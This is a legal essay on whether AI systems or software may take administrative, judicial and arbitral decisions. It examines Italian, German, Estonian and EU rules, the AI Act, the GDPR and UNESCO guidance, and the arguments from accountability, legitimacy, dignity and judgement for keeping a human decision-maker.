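A French authority must tell people how far an algorithm contributed to a decision, which data it processed and with what parameters, even if the algorithm only assisted an official (Kastanas and Pavlidis, 2025, *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*).

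According to Galetta and D'Ancona's *Italy* (2026), no Italian rule defines an automated administrative decision, and the general law on administrative procedure only tells authorities to use automated means to be more efficient. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, filled this gap in 2019 after teachers challenged software that had assigned them to schools far from home.

In April 2019 the court welcomed automation for standardised procedures that involve no discretion. By December it no longer saw any reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions of that kind, but it required a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or refuting the automated result, so that the algorithm is never the sole basis for a decision. The word "capable" leaves some doubt about whether an official must check each case or only be able to do so.

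Law 132/2025 removes most of that doubt for AI. Under its Article 14, AI may only support an authority's decisions, and the person who decides keeps that power and is solely responsible for the result. The Italian rule is stricter than UNESCO's Recommendation, which would allow an agency to be the responsible party. But it covers only AI, so software that applies fixed rules is still governed by the court's 2019 principle. It could also be unfair to officials, because someone who has three minutes for each file would answer for the system's errors, while the manager who set that pace would not.

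### Four decisions

The income tax of an employee with one salary is a good candidate for automation because the tax office already has the employer's figures and the law fixes the rate. In Norway, which is outside the EU, authorities have automated most tax decisions on individuals, according to research cited in *Evolving AI-based automation* (Galetta and Hofmann, 2023). Automation is harder if the employee deducts the cost of a trip that was partly work and partly holiday. The law still prescribes one correct result, but somebody has to judge what the trip was for. A German taxpayer can explain the trip in a special field on the tax return, which sends the return to an official.

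A student grant usually depends on enrolment and family income, which software can check. Norway's state loan fund for students processes more than 70% of applications automatically. But under Germany's student aid law, a student who changes course may need an "important reason" to keep the grant. Deciding whether a reason is important involves no discretion, because a court can fully review the decision. Section 35a excludes discretionary decisions from automation, but read literally, that would not stop software from making this one.

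Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer discuss a broader reading of section 35a that would also exclude decisions that depend on vague legal terms an algorithm cannot apply, such as "prevailing public interest", but they find no support for it in the provision's history. The social code, which governs student aid, handles this problem better, because a dispute over a student's reason for changing course is enough reason for an official to look at the file.

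A residence permit for a spouse is a harder case. If the law entitles a resident's spouse to a permit, the decision is bound. But if the authority suspects a sham marriage, it has to interview the couple and decide whether to believe them, which leaves almost nothing else to decide. The Finnish approach fits this case well, because an official can assess the marriage and leave the software to check the passport and issue the permit. Automatic approval is also easier to defend than automatic refusal, as in the EU's travel authorisation scheme.

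When a child protection agency considers removing a child, it must predict how much danger the child is in and choose between removal, supervision and help at home. The German general rule and the Finnish rule both prevent software from making this decision alone. Section 28 of the Swedish Act does not, but other Swedish legislation largely does, because it requires an administrative court, not the agency, to order compulsory care. A general permission to automate can therefore cover fewer decisions than it appears to.

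### Choices inside the software

Galetta and Hofmann consider it almost impossible to separate genuine discretion clearly from the openness of ordinary legal language. They call it an illusion that authorities can remove discretion by automating, because somebody must interpret the law to program it. Suppose a grant depends on a student's income in December, and her wages for December arrive on 2 January. The programmer has to decide which month the wages count towards, probably without asking a lawyer. That decision then applies to every student, whereas an official might have made the same one for a single student.

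The Dutch Council of State addressed this problem in the *Aerius* cases of 2017 and 2018, which concerned software that calculates nitrogen pollution. It held that authorities must disclose the basic choices behind an automated system promptly and without being asked. Such disclosure would at least let the student find out that someone had chosen January.

Austria settles in advance how discretion will be used. German scholars accept this in borderline cases, such as where internal guidelines already bind officials or only one result would be lawful. Settling discretion in advance would also make treatment more equal. But an official can usually depart from a guideline in an unusual case, while software can do so only if its designers foresaw the exception or gave people a way to leave the automated process. A reliable way to reach an official therefore protects people better than a list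 of decisions that lawyers classify as leaving no discretion.

The distinction also does little to limit decision support. German law places few restrictions on systems that only advise, so an agency barred from automating a discretionary decision can buy a recommendation tool and have an official sign the decision. Galetta and Hofmann doubt that this official can exercise real discretion, because nobody has time to repeat by hand a search that the software ran across several databases.

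SCHUFA limits this workaround, because a decision that draws strongly on the recommendation may need its own legal basis, which section 35a cannot provide where the authority has discretion. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report a commentator's objection that the CJEU has weakened legal protection by replacing a simple test, whether a human took part, with one that is hard to prove. However, an official could satisfy the simple test just by signing the decision.

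### Can a member state be stricter than the AI Act?

Because the AI Act harmonises the market, member states may not impose extra obligations that hinder the free movement of AI systems, including the great majority that are neither banned nor high-risk. Mir describes the Act as a "regulatory shield" for developers. Recital 1 also rules out national restrictions on the *use* of AI systems unless the Act expressly authorises them.

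A supplier could use this against Italy's law, arguing that a system able to decide by itself is worth less in a country where it may only advise. The supplier could add that the Act expressly lets states adopt stricter laws on facial recognition, and that states would not need this permission if they were already free to be stricter.

The better arguments still support Mir's view that states may be stricter with their own authorities. Article 26(3) of the Act preserves deployers' duties under national law. The GDPR makes many automated decisions depend on national authorisation, so a parliament that withholds it is using a choice EU law gave it. A rule that an official must sign a residence permit also concerns the exercise of public power, and the supplier can still sell the same software as an advisory tool.

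Marchetti (2026), in *European Union*, likewise describes the Act as a set of minimum rules and safeguards for administrations. She reads Article 14 of the Act together with Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring human involvement when EU bodies use AI to decide individual cases, which goes further than the wording of either article. If her reading were applied to national authorities, the Austrian reform would conflict with EU law wherever an authority used high-risk AI.

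Member states can most safely set stricter rules when a law regulates the authority rather than the product, as in "Only an official may refuse a residence permit." A ban on selling permit software unless the company publishes its source code is much more vulnerable to legal challenge, because it adds a condition for entering a market that the Act has harmonised. A law that forbids authorities to *buy* software with secret code falls between the two. It binds only the state, but the state is the only customer for a system that decides on residence permits, so the law would affect the supplier in the same way as a ban on sales.

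## May an AI system decide a court case?

Courts are the only area where the EU AI Act seems to state outright that a person must decide. According to Recital 61, AI tools can support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it, because "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

No article of the Act repeats that sentence, and a recital alone is not enough to overturn a judgment. The articles only classify AI that assists courts as high-risk. Anyone in the EU who disputes a claim is still very probably entitled to a human judge, but mainly because of fundamental rights, data protection law and national constitutions.

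### What the Act's articles add

Point 8(a) of Annex III covers AI systems intended to "assist" a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and law, or in applying the law to the facts. For welfare benefits, by contrast, Annex III mentions systems that grant or revoke them. The drafters apparently expected AI to decide some benefit claims but no court cases, which fits recital 61.

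A court would probably treat a system that decided cases without a judge as high-risk, because it does exactly the work that point 8(a) describes. The supplier could argue that such a system does not "assist" anyone and so falls outside the category. If that argument succeeded, suppliers of the most dangerous systems would have the fewest duties. The European Commission reads the provision broadly and considers that a system that helps to apply the law to a case can be high-risk even if it never recommends an outcome.

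Recital 61 may have most effect through Article 14, which requires human oversight to match the risk. A court interpreting Article 14 for a judgment-drafting tool could use the recital to conclude that a judge must form a view on every case. But the recital's term "human-driven" is vague, since a person can direct a process without making each decision in it. A benefits claimant has no comparable recital to rely on.

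### What else could require a human judge

Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a hearing before "an independent and impartial tribunal previously established by law". The Charter has the same legal rank as the EU treaties, above any regulation or national statute, but it binds member states only when they implement EU law. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights provides a very similar guarantee in ordinary civil and criminal cases.

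Neither article explicitly requires a human judge, but there are good grounds for reading that requirement into both. In *Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen on merit, with technical competence and moral integrity. It is hard to see how software could have moral integrity. Independence is a more practical argument. Rules that protect judges from dismissal do not make software independent of the ministry that buys, configures and updates it, and whoever configures it could influence thousands of judgments at once.

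Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, concluded in October 2025 that the right to an independent tribunal requires access to a human judge, according to Scoop's *States Must Avoid Techno-Solutionism, Keep Judges In Control Of AI Use*. A special rapporteur is an independent expert, so her conclusion may persuade courts but does not bind them.

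A person can have access to a human judge even if a judge does not take the first decision. Since *Öztürk v Germany* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights has let administrative authorities impose minor fines if the person fined can then take the case to a proper court. A government could argue by analogy that software may issue the first decision in a simple money claim, as long as either party can then bring the whole dispute before a judge. This argument is convincing where nobody disputes the debt, but weak where the appeal covers only points of law, because no human judge would assess the facts.

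The GDPR applies to courts, so Article 22 forbids a solely automated judgment against an individual unless a statute authorises it. The Law Enforcement Directive contains the equivalent rule for criminal cases. The GDPR does not protect companies that go to court. Data protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a litigant would normally have to raise Article 22 on appeal.

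National constitutions can be harder to get around. Article 92 of Germany's Basic Law entrusts judicial power to "the judges", so parliament would probably have to amend it to allow AI judgments. Article 101 of the Italian constitution makes judges subject only to the law. In *L'intelligenza artificiale e il lavoro del giudice*, De Robbio (2026) treats Italy's new AI law as a test of that article, and also considers AI-run research databases and the pressure on judges to produce more. If a private company's software selects the precedents a judge reads, she may be less independent than she appears, even if she writes every word of her judgments.

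### Where the European Commission draws the line

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page gives worked examples for point 8(a). In the table, "exempt" means that a system belongs to the high-risk category but the Act's filter can exclude it.

| AI system | Commission's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts judgments or their reasoning | High-risk | It interprets and applies the law |
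| Drafts small-claims decisions or orders for payment | High-risk | It is too close to the decision for an exemption |
| Analyses a case and suggests how precedents apply | High-risk | It influences the decision |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Exempt | The task is narrow or preparatory |
| Improves the style of a finished judgment | Exempt | The content does not change |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside | It records without analysing |
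| Assigns cases by speciality and workload | Outside | The task is administrative |

A small added function can remove a tool's exemption. If the sorting tool also recommends whether a claim is admissible, it is no longer exempt, even if court staff review the recommendation. A tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and points out a factual question she has missed is exempt, but not if it also suggests the answer.

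The Commission's treatment of transcription is open to criticism. It accepts that transcripts become part of the court file and that mistakes in them may affect fundamental rights. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026), Estonia's courts use a transcription system called Salme that is about 92% accurate, and clerks correct the text where necessary. If the software drops the word "not" from a witness's answer and the clerk misses it, the judge may rely on false evidence even if the judge's reasoning is sound.

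Whoever controls the criteria for assigning cases could also influence the results, because two judges may take very different views of the same asylum appeal. The Commission's position is easy to defend for criteria such as workload and holidays, but a system that learned to send cases to the judges who close them fastest would deserve more scrutiny.

Whether an AI system is high-risk also depends on its intended user. A psychologist appointed by a family court to report on a child may be acting on the court's behalf, so an AI system intended for that work can be high-risk. The Commission excludes systems intended for the parties and their lawyers, and it does not count an expert hired by one of the parents as acting for the court.

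### Signing small-claims judgments in bulk

A tenant sues her former landlord, a company, for a deposit of €900. The court's AI system reads the claim, the defence and the photographs of the flat, then drafts a judgment for the landlord with two pages of reasons. A judge signs 120 such drafts within an hour, spending 30 seconds on the tenant's case.

The system is high-risk even though a judge signs each draft. She can reject any draft, so the court could claim to comply with Article 14 once it applies in December 2027. The tenant could reply, citing recital 61, that reviewing a judgment for 30 seconds is not effective oversight.

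Her argument under Article 22 of the GDPR is stronger. The judge had no meaningful part in the decision, so a law that has judges decide small claims is not enough to authorise it. The landlord could not have used this argument if it had lost, because it is a company.

The tenant could also argue that she never had a fair hearing, since a court must consider the parties' main arguments. The reasons in a judgment are normally the best evidence that the court did so. But the software produces fluent reasons whether or not the judge has opened the file, so they don't show that anyone considered the tenant's photographs. Many countries keep judicial deliberations secret, so she would find it difficult to learn how long the judge spent on the case. They often restrict appeals in small claims too, so she may have no higher court to complain to.

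The judge could also use the same software and still decide the case herself. She would first read the claim and the defence, look at the photographs and decide that the damage was there before the tenant moved in. She could then have the system write up her conclusion and check the text herself. The Commission would class the system as high-risk either way.

### Estonia's "robot judge"

In March 2019, Wired reported that Estonia was designing an AI judge for small claims. The story spread widely. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated that the justice ministry had given the task to Ott Velsberg, the country's chief data officer, and that a human judge could revise the AI's decisions.

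The Estonian Ministry of Justice denied the claim nearly three years later. Its *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls the Wired article misleading and states that the Estonian public sector had no such project "or even an ambition" to have one. The ministry was using machine learning to transcribe hearings and remove personal data from published judgments.

It also announced a more modest plan, to automate orders for payment. In this procedure, the court orders a debtor to pay the sum a creditor claims unless the debtor contests the claim. The department that handles these orders processed about half of Estonia's civil cases, and the documents its software generated needed no signature.

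By March 2026 Estonia had a semi-automated procedure for claims of up to €8,000, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. Software issues payment orders from information the parties supply, and creditors can enforce these orders like judgments. People still handle certain steps, such as determining whether the court has jurisdiction and making sure the documents reach the debtor. The official description of the procedure does not expressly state that the initial decision is semi-automated.

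Estonia therefore has software that issues enforceable court orders, but no AI judge. If the software only follows fixed rules, the AI Act does not cover it, though Article 22 of the GDPR may. These orders are easiest to defend when the debtor agrees that the money is due. A debtor's silence is weaker evidence of the debt, because the debtor may not have understood the letter. Proper delivery is therefore one of the most important things for a person to check.

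Estonia's judicial development plan for 2024–2030 goes further, calling for AI to help manage simpler procedures and draft decisions in standard cases, while judges keep final responsibility. In 2020, Chief Justice Villu Kõve did not rule out AI resolving some standard matters "from beginning to end", with people involved only in disputes or appeals.

### UNESCO's rules for courts

Under paragraph 63 of UNESCO's Recommendation, states should strengthen the judiciary's ability to make decisions about AI, including its use in judges' own deliberations. Any use of AI by courts should come with safeguards for human rights, the rule of law, judicial independence and human oversight. The paragraph therefore allows for AI influencing a judge's thinking, and it does not expressly require a person to make the judgment. Under paragraph 26, a human should make the final determination where the consequences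 are hard to reverse. That clearly covers a long prison sentence but probably not a judgment over a €900 deposit.

UNESCO's more detailed *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* followed in December 2025. They contain 15 principles, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes them as a reference point for national and local rules, so they do not bind judges on their own.

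UNESCO's (2024) consultation draft had 13 principles. Under the one on human oversight, courts should not "rely exclusively on AI systems" for decisions that may harm people's rights. Another made both the organisations that deploy AI and the individuals who use it responsible for decisions taken with its support. *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*, a summary of the final text by the law firm Marval, reports the broader limit that courts should not delegate judicial functions to AI or let it decisively influence their decisions.

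A judge who reads every file but always adopts the software's draft does not rely exclusively on the software, yet its influence may well be decisive. A limit on decisive influence could therefore cover her even if a limit on exclusive reliance would not. This broader limit is close to the CJEU's "draws strongly" test in SCHUFA.

UNESCO wrote the guidelines after a survey it ran between September 2023 and April 2024. Over 500 people in 96 countries responded, according to ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*. Of these, 44% had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training on AI. The respondents were "judicial operators", a term that for UNESCO includes prosecutors and lawyers, so the 44% does not refer to judges alone. In a more recent survey of American federal judges, over 60% of the 112 respondents used at least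 one AI tool and 30% used AI for legal research, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026).

### Rules that reserve the judgment to judges

The Italian Parliament's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), in force since 10 October 2025, contains one of the clearest national rules. Under Article 15, only the judge may decide how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and what order to make. Because the article covers the assessment of evidence as well as the result, it is very hard for a judge to justify signing AI-drafted rulings in bulk. The law also reserves administrative decisions to officials.

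Article 15 protects judicial independence less. Until Italy has fully implemented the AI Act, the article gives the Ministry of Justice the power to authorise AI systems in the ordinary courts. Satterthwaite argues instead that the judiciary must be responsible for adopting any innovation that might affect judges' decisions. Judge Opperman of the Johannesburg High Court made a similar argument in a separate judgment in *FJL v TGO*, according to Polity's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Judicial decision-making* (2026).

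Paraguay's Supreme Court adopted its own AI rules, Resolution 12.677, in 2026. Universidad de los Andes' *Operational Policy establishing guidelines for the use of Artificial Intelligence systems* lists the resolution as mandatory for judges and court staff throughout the country. According to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*, UNESCO helped develop the policy, which limits AI to a supporting role and requires courts to disclose when AI tools influence proceedings. Without this disclosure, the tenant could lose her case and never learn that software had drafted the judgment.

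Few dispute that human judges should decide court cases. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) found no country where AI replaces them, even in China, where AI prepares draft decisions in simple cases. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that a new position statement in England and Wales allows AI to support court work but not to replace judicial decisions.

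Courts disagree much more about whether AI may write the judgment. In New York, judges may let AI draft text but may not delegate their judgment to it, according to the courts' advisory committee on AI. Quebec's courts forbid judges to use generative AI to draft the reasons for their decisions, according to Lee (2026) in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, but judges may still use AI to correct or translate text they have written. The Quebec courts adopted their guidelines after a newspaper reported in March 2026 that a judgment cited cases that did not exist. In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala, in India, barred its district judges from using generative AI for decisions or legal reasoning, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

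New York's position is consistent with tradition, because judges have long let their clerks write first drafts. Quebec's stricter rule has a better justification than caution alone, because judges sometimes discover while writing that their conclusion does not follow from the evidence. A judge who receives finished reasons loses that check.

A French report discussed in *La transformation numérique de la justice* (2025) went further and found no form of AI decision support acceptable for judges. One objection was that a language model trained on published judgments has access only to the final text, not to the hearing or the exchange of arguments. Another was that it may give many routine rulings more weight than a few landmark ones. Better models may reduce the weighting problem, but they cannot learn about a hearing from a judgment that does not describe it.

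### Arbitration

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private person or panel settle their dispute. Public authority becomes involved when a state court enforces the result, known as the award.

The AI Act treats an arbitrator's software much like a judge's. Point 8(a) includes alternative dispute resolution, and recital 61 limits this to proceedings that have legal effects for the parties. According to the European Commission, arbitration generally qualifies because awards are final and enforceable. Mediation normally does not, since the parties remain free to reject a settlement. A proceeding qualifies even if its outcome binds only one side, such as the trader in a consumer dispute.

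The limits on who may decide are looser in arbitration than in court. Recital 61 of the AI Act refers to judges, not arbitrators, when it discusses final decision-making. People can also give up their right to a court if they do so freely. The GDPR's exceptions for contracts and explicit consent, which rarely help a public authority, may be available too. If two shipping companies agreed to let an AI system settle a dispute over a damaged container, the GDPR would not protect either company's data. The AI Act would require oversight, but it is unclear whether it would require a human to make the decision.

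National law may still prevent parties from appointing an AI system as arbitrator. Article 1450 of France's Code of Civil Procedure allows only natural persons to act as arbitrators in domestic cases. The 1958 New York Convention allows a court to refuse to enforce a foreign award that conflicts with its country's public policy. A company that wins before an AI arbitrator might therefore be unable to collect its money abroad, which is a good commercial reason to choose a human.

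How much help that arbitrator may accept depends largely on what the parties have agreed. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, recalls assisting the arbitrator in a 1999 South African arbitration and writing the first draft of the award. The losing company claimed that the arbitrator had delegated his decision. The Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work under the arbitrator's direction.

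By analogy, parties could agree to let an arbitrator draft with AI. An arbitrator who secretly gave the file to a chatbot would have no such agreement to rely on, and one who asked the chatbot which side should win would be delegating more than the drafting. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of using AI models to infer what parties intended where their contract is silent, advises judges and arbitrators not to have models draft their decisions.

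Consent to arbitration means much less when one side has no real choice. The speed skater Claudia Pechstein had to accept arbitration to compete professionally. In *Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights held that such compulsory arbitration must offer the guarantees of a fair trial. An AI arbitrator imposed through an employer's or a sports federation's standard terms would therefore face nearly the same objections as an AI judge.

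In 2025, the EU amended its rules on alternative dispute resolution for consumer disputes. The parties must be told when automated means play a part in the decision, and they may ask for a person to review the outcome. These safeguards also cover software that is not AI. The rules allow a machine to decide first, so a consumer who does not ask for a review may never have a person consider the complaint.

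## Why should the final decision belong to a person?

Legislators have required human involvement in official decisions more often than they have explained why. Huq (2020) complained in *A Right to a Human Decision* that no jurisdiction had clearly justified such a right or worked out where it should apply. Huq examined the possible justifications and found that none supports a general right. Legal scholars in Spain and Italy defend a "reserve of humanity", a core of public decisions that the law keeps for people. Shany (2023) observes that lawmakers have justified new human rights by moral claims, analysis of the problem and broad political support. The right to a human decision has considerable political support, as UNESCO's text shows, but its moral basis is disputed.

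People take part in every AI decision at some stage because they choose the training data and the goal. Huq therefore concludes that a right to a human decision means something only if a person must exercise judgement after the system has assessed the individual. In the disability claimant's case, the law could require an official to decide before a refusal takes effect. It could let software decide, as long as the agency is responsible for the result. Or it could give her the right to have an official review the refusal if she asks.

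### Accountability

A public authority that harms someone should have to repair the damage and face consequences if it acted badly. A machine has no money to pay compensation, and a penalty would not deter it. A person must therefore take the decision, so that somebody can answer for it. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) likewise bases legal liability on the abilities to compensate victims and to be deterred, which it describes as inherently human, "so far".

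In a speech to AI experts on 30 October, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) warned against giving AI systems rights or legal personality. He said this would risk "obscuring human responsibility" and leave injured people to confront "a faceless entity" (English version reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *Report from the Vatican*).

The conclusion does not follow, because an agency is not a human being either, yet it can pay compensation and change its behaviour after losing in court. If software wrongly stops the disability claimant's payment, the agency can restore it, pay the arrears and discipline the manager who approved the system. She is probably better off claiming against the agency than against a caseworker.

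A defender of the argument can reply that an agency acts only through people, so if nobody considered her case, the manager may blame the supplier, and the supplier may blame the agency's data. That danger is real, but the agency can reduce it by keeping records and naming an official who answers for the system. Having someone sign every refusal could make things worse by shifting the blame to a hurried official.

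Accountability requires someone to answer for the decision, but it matters little whether that person made it. UNESCO's rule on ultimate responsibility, the OECD's accountability principle and the AI Act's duties for deployers all fit this argument, and none of them requires an official to read the case file.

Leo XIV states that certain decisions "must never be delegated", but then sets a weaker requirement, that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force remain subject to "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". A government could claim to meet that requirement with a well-trained monitoring team. He is stricter about killing, and urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He thinks the most urgent need may be for institutions that can examine decisions about AI and provide remedies, which is a demand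 for accountability.

### Legitimacy

An authority has only the powers that the law gives it. The law normally gives decision-making power to an office, and the office holder may not delegate it without permission. Software holds no office, so if it refuses a claim, the refusal does not come from anyone with the legal power to decide.

The obvious objection is that parliament can allow software to decide, as Sweden's has done in general terms. Ponce Solé (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial*, notes that Spanish law defines "automated administrative action" as an act that an authority carries out entirely by electronic means, without the direct involvement of a public employee. If a valid statute allows this, no official is giving away a power that belongs to the office.

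One reply comes from Giovanni Gallone, a member of Italy's Council of State, who wrote a 2023 book on the reserve of humanity. According to De Luca (2023), in *G. Gallone, Riserva di umanità e funzioni amministrative*, he derives the reserve from human dignity and ranks it above ordinary legislation. Gallone (2024), in *Riserva di umanità, intelligenza artificiale e funzione giurisdizionale alla luce dell'IA Act*, sees a similar reserve emerging in court proceedings with the AI Act. If he is right, an ordinary statute cannot authorise full automation of decisions within the reserve. But the limit would then come from dignity, and the rules on delegation would add nothing to it. A Spanish article, *Inteligencia artificial, poder normativo y bien común en la Unión Europea*, similarly defends an "irreducible core of human decision-making", based on the human person and the common good.

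A more modest reply concerns vague statutes. If parliament lets the agency assess incapacity for work "by automated means", neither parliament nor any official has decided who counts as incapable. The answer depends on patterns in old files and settings the supplier chose. This is a good objection to such a statute, but parliament could meet it without putting an official in charge of each case, either by writing the criteria into the law or by requiring the agency to approve them in a form people can read.

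Huq recognises that human decision-makers also restrain the state because they cost money, so an authority that needs them uses its powers less. They can also apply a loosely worded law in ways lawmakers did not foresee, whereas the machine-learning tools he studied need a fully specified goal. Huq thinks other institutions could provide the same restraint, but he may underestimate the importance of cost. An agency that can reassess every disability claimant overnight for almost nothing has a power that parliament probably did not imagine when it wrote the statute for caseworkers.

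Legitimacy requires a person to make the decision only until the legislature validly permits otherwise. None of the three frameworks states this argument directly. The OECD asks for respect for the rule of law, UNESCO lets people cede control in limited contexts, and the AI Act leaves it to other laws to authorise automated decisions.

### Dignity

Before the state seriously harms someone, it owes her consideration rather than processing her as an object. It must attend to her situation and her reasons. Only someone who understands from experience what such harm means can give her that consideration, so a person must make the decision.

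Leo XIV supports the last premise in his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, which says that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know "from within" what work or friendship means. In an interview quoted in LUMSA's *The European Union Artificial Intelligence Regulation 2024*, Ponce Solé, a professor of administrative law in Barcelona, more bluntly calls machines "psychopaths" because they have no empathy. The comparison is a problem for his argument, since people who lack empathy can also hold public office.

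Decisions made by people can also violate human dignity. Huq cites a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked aircraft in some circumstances. The court objected that the law treated people as objects and stripped them of their rights, an objection that would apply even if a person gave the order.

Human involvement can also be too brief to show respect for the person affected. Nevada planned to use AI to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). The tool would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend a result. A referee would either sign the decision or revise it, but the state's employment department would investigate any discrepancy, which would give referees a reason not to disagree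 with the tool.

Huq adds that a proper hearing may also be humiliating. A welfare claimant has to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who may dislike her, and she may find an impersonal system easier to bear. An automated decision with full reasons could show her more respect than a hurried official's decision with none. He also argues that "dignity" is too vague to settle the matter, citing a survey that found five meanings of the word in the opinions of US Supreme Court justices.

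These objections defeat the case for token human involvement, which defenders of dignity have no reason to protect, but they do not show that real attention is worthless. A woman who spends an hour explaining why she cannot work may value being understood, even if she loses. Huq suspects that this need is partly a habit, and that the next generation may find automated decisions perfectly sensible. Cary Coglianese, an American law professor, similarly suggests in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* that the public may in time call for AI to make government decisions. They may be right about future opinion, but people's willingness to accept automated decisions does not determine what the state owes them.

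Another version of the argument is that software judges people as members of a group. Huq tests it with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop screen is blue 90% of the time. A friend who walks past and sees blue has evidence that depends on the screen's actual color, while the owner, who is out, can only rely on the odds. An agency that finds a claimant guilty of fraud because 90% of people with similar records committed it is also relying on the odds, and would have reached the same finding if she had been honest.

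Huq accepts that this difference can matter for blame, though less for predictions. But an agency can supply its software with evidence about the individual, and an official can rely on a stereotype. The example is therefore about what evidence a decision rests on, whether a person or software makes it. The AI Act takes the same approach when it bans predicting crime solely from a profile.

If dignity belongs to the claimant, it would be odd to force her into a hearing she finds degrading. For most decisions, dignity supports giving people a choice, like the opt-out in Austria's reform. But it supports requiring a human decision when the state imprisons someone, deports them or takes away their child. People in those situations are rarely free to choose, and the child has no say. UNESCO's "final human determination" fits this argument best, followed by recital 61 of the AI Act, which covers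 judges. The OECD dropped its nearest equivalent in 2024.

### Judgement

The people who draft a rule cannot foresee every case, and applying the rule to an unusual case may defeat its purpose. Somebody must be able to notice when this happens and depart from the rule, so if software cannot do that, a person has to make the decision.

Ponce Solé argues that statistical AI lacks the empathy and the capacity for abductive inference it would need to make final decisions. Abductive inference is reasoning from a surprising fact to its most likely explanation. His example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when computers reported an American missile launch. Petrov had to judge whether an attack or a fault better explained the report. He decided it was a false alarm and did nothing, which may have prevented a nuclear war.

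Corrêa and colleagues give a more ordinary example of empathy. A teacher talks to a student with poor results and learns that he has an undiagnosed illness or looks after his siblings. She gives him more time, whereas he would have failed under a rigid standard.

Ponce Solé sees a different defect in software that follows pre-written rules, because it fixes in advance how discretion will be used. He concludes that the law should bar full automation of discretionary decisions and confine AI to supporting the official, a principle he calls the reserve of humanity. He accepts that AI is less affected by fatigue than people and can treat similar cases more consistently, and he cites work by Coglianese and Lai on its efficiency. But he points out that a programming error can affect far more people than one official's mistake, and that predictions from old data favour the status quo even though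 people change.

His conclusion applies to "the current state of the art", and he last updated the article in March 2024. AI systems have become far more capable since then. Huq also predicted in 2020 that machines would not handle decisions with an ethical element in the foreseeable future, and that now looks wrong. A language model can now read the claimant's letter, notice that her certificate is late because her doctor died, a detail a tired official might miss, and propose an exception.

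Human discretion can also be arbitrary. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines no longer bound judges. According to Huq, sentencing differences between judges then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial disparities. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the idea that machines should take over because people judge badly. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Their warning is fair, but a particular official may still weigh those considerations badly.

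A better reply is that noticing an exception does not give anyone the authority to make it. Whoever excuses the late certificate decides that the purpose of the rule outweighs its wording. A model that does this for one claimant will probably do it for thousands, which would change the agency's policy. Someone with authority over that policy should approve the change, but can do so once for all similar cases.

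The argument also does not apply to bound decisions, such as whether to grant a resident's parking permit. Huq observes that if a statute lists all the relevant facts, an unexpected fact cannot change the result.

Judgement therefore requires a way for unusual cases to reach someone who may depart from the rule. Where the law grants discretion, caution is still a reason to let an official decide, but this reason weakens as AI improves. The AI Act's power to "disregard, override or reverse" an output fits the argument closely, and the OECD's "capacity for human agency and oversight" fits it more loosely. UNESCO's staff member who can correct a decision helps people who know that their case is unusual.

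### Human review on request

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure. This right would supplement rules for AI systems as a whole. If it led to human review, an agency could automate routine cases and have officials review the disputed ones.

Huq retells a case that shows the appeal of giving the final decision to a person. Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result.

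Huq nevertheless opposes a general right to human review. The people who ask for it may be the wealthier or better informed, not those the system has wronged. Some will lie, and an official cannot easily tell them from honest applicants. Overturning a correct refusal also uses money that could have gone to someone in need. Huq is sceptical even of a narrower right for people who narrowly missed the threshold. He fears that correcting single cases will distract authorities from repairing the system.

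Huq tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human one. The system would have to use sound training data, meet common industry standards of performance, and respect due process, privacy and equality. Coglianese takes up the idea as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the existing right has failed to ensure accuracy or protect dignity. He would replace the focus on human decisions with legal mechanisms that foster human agency.

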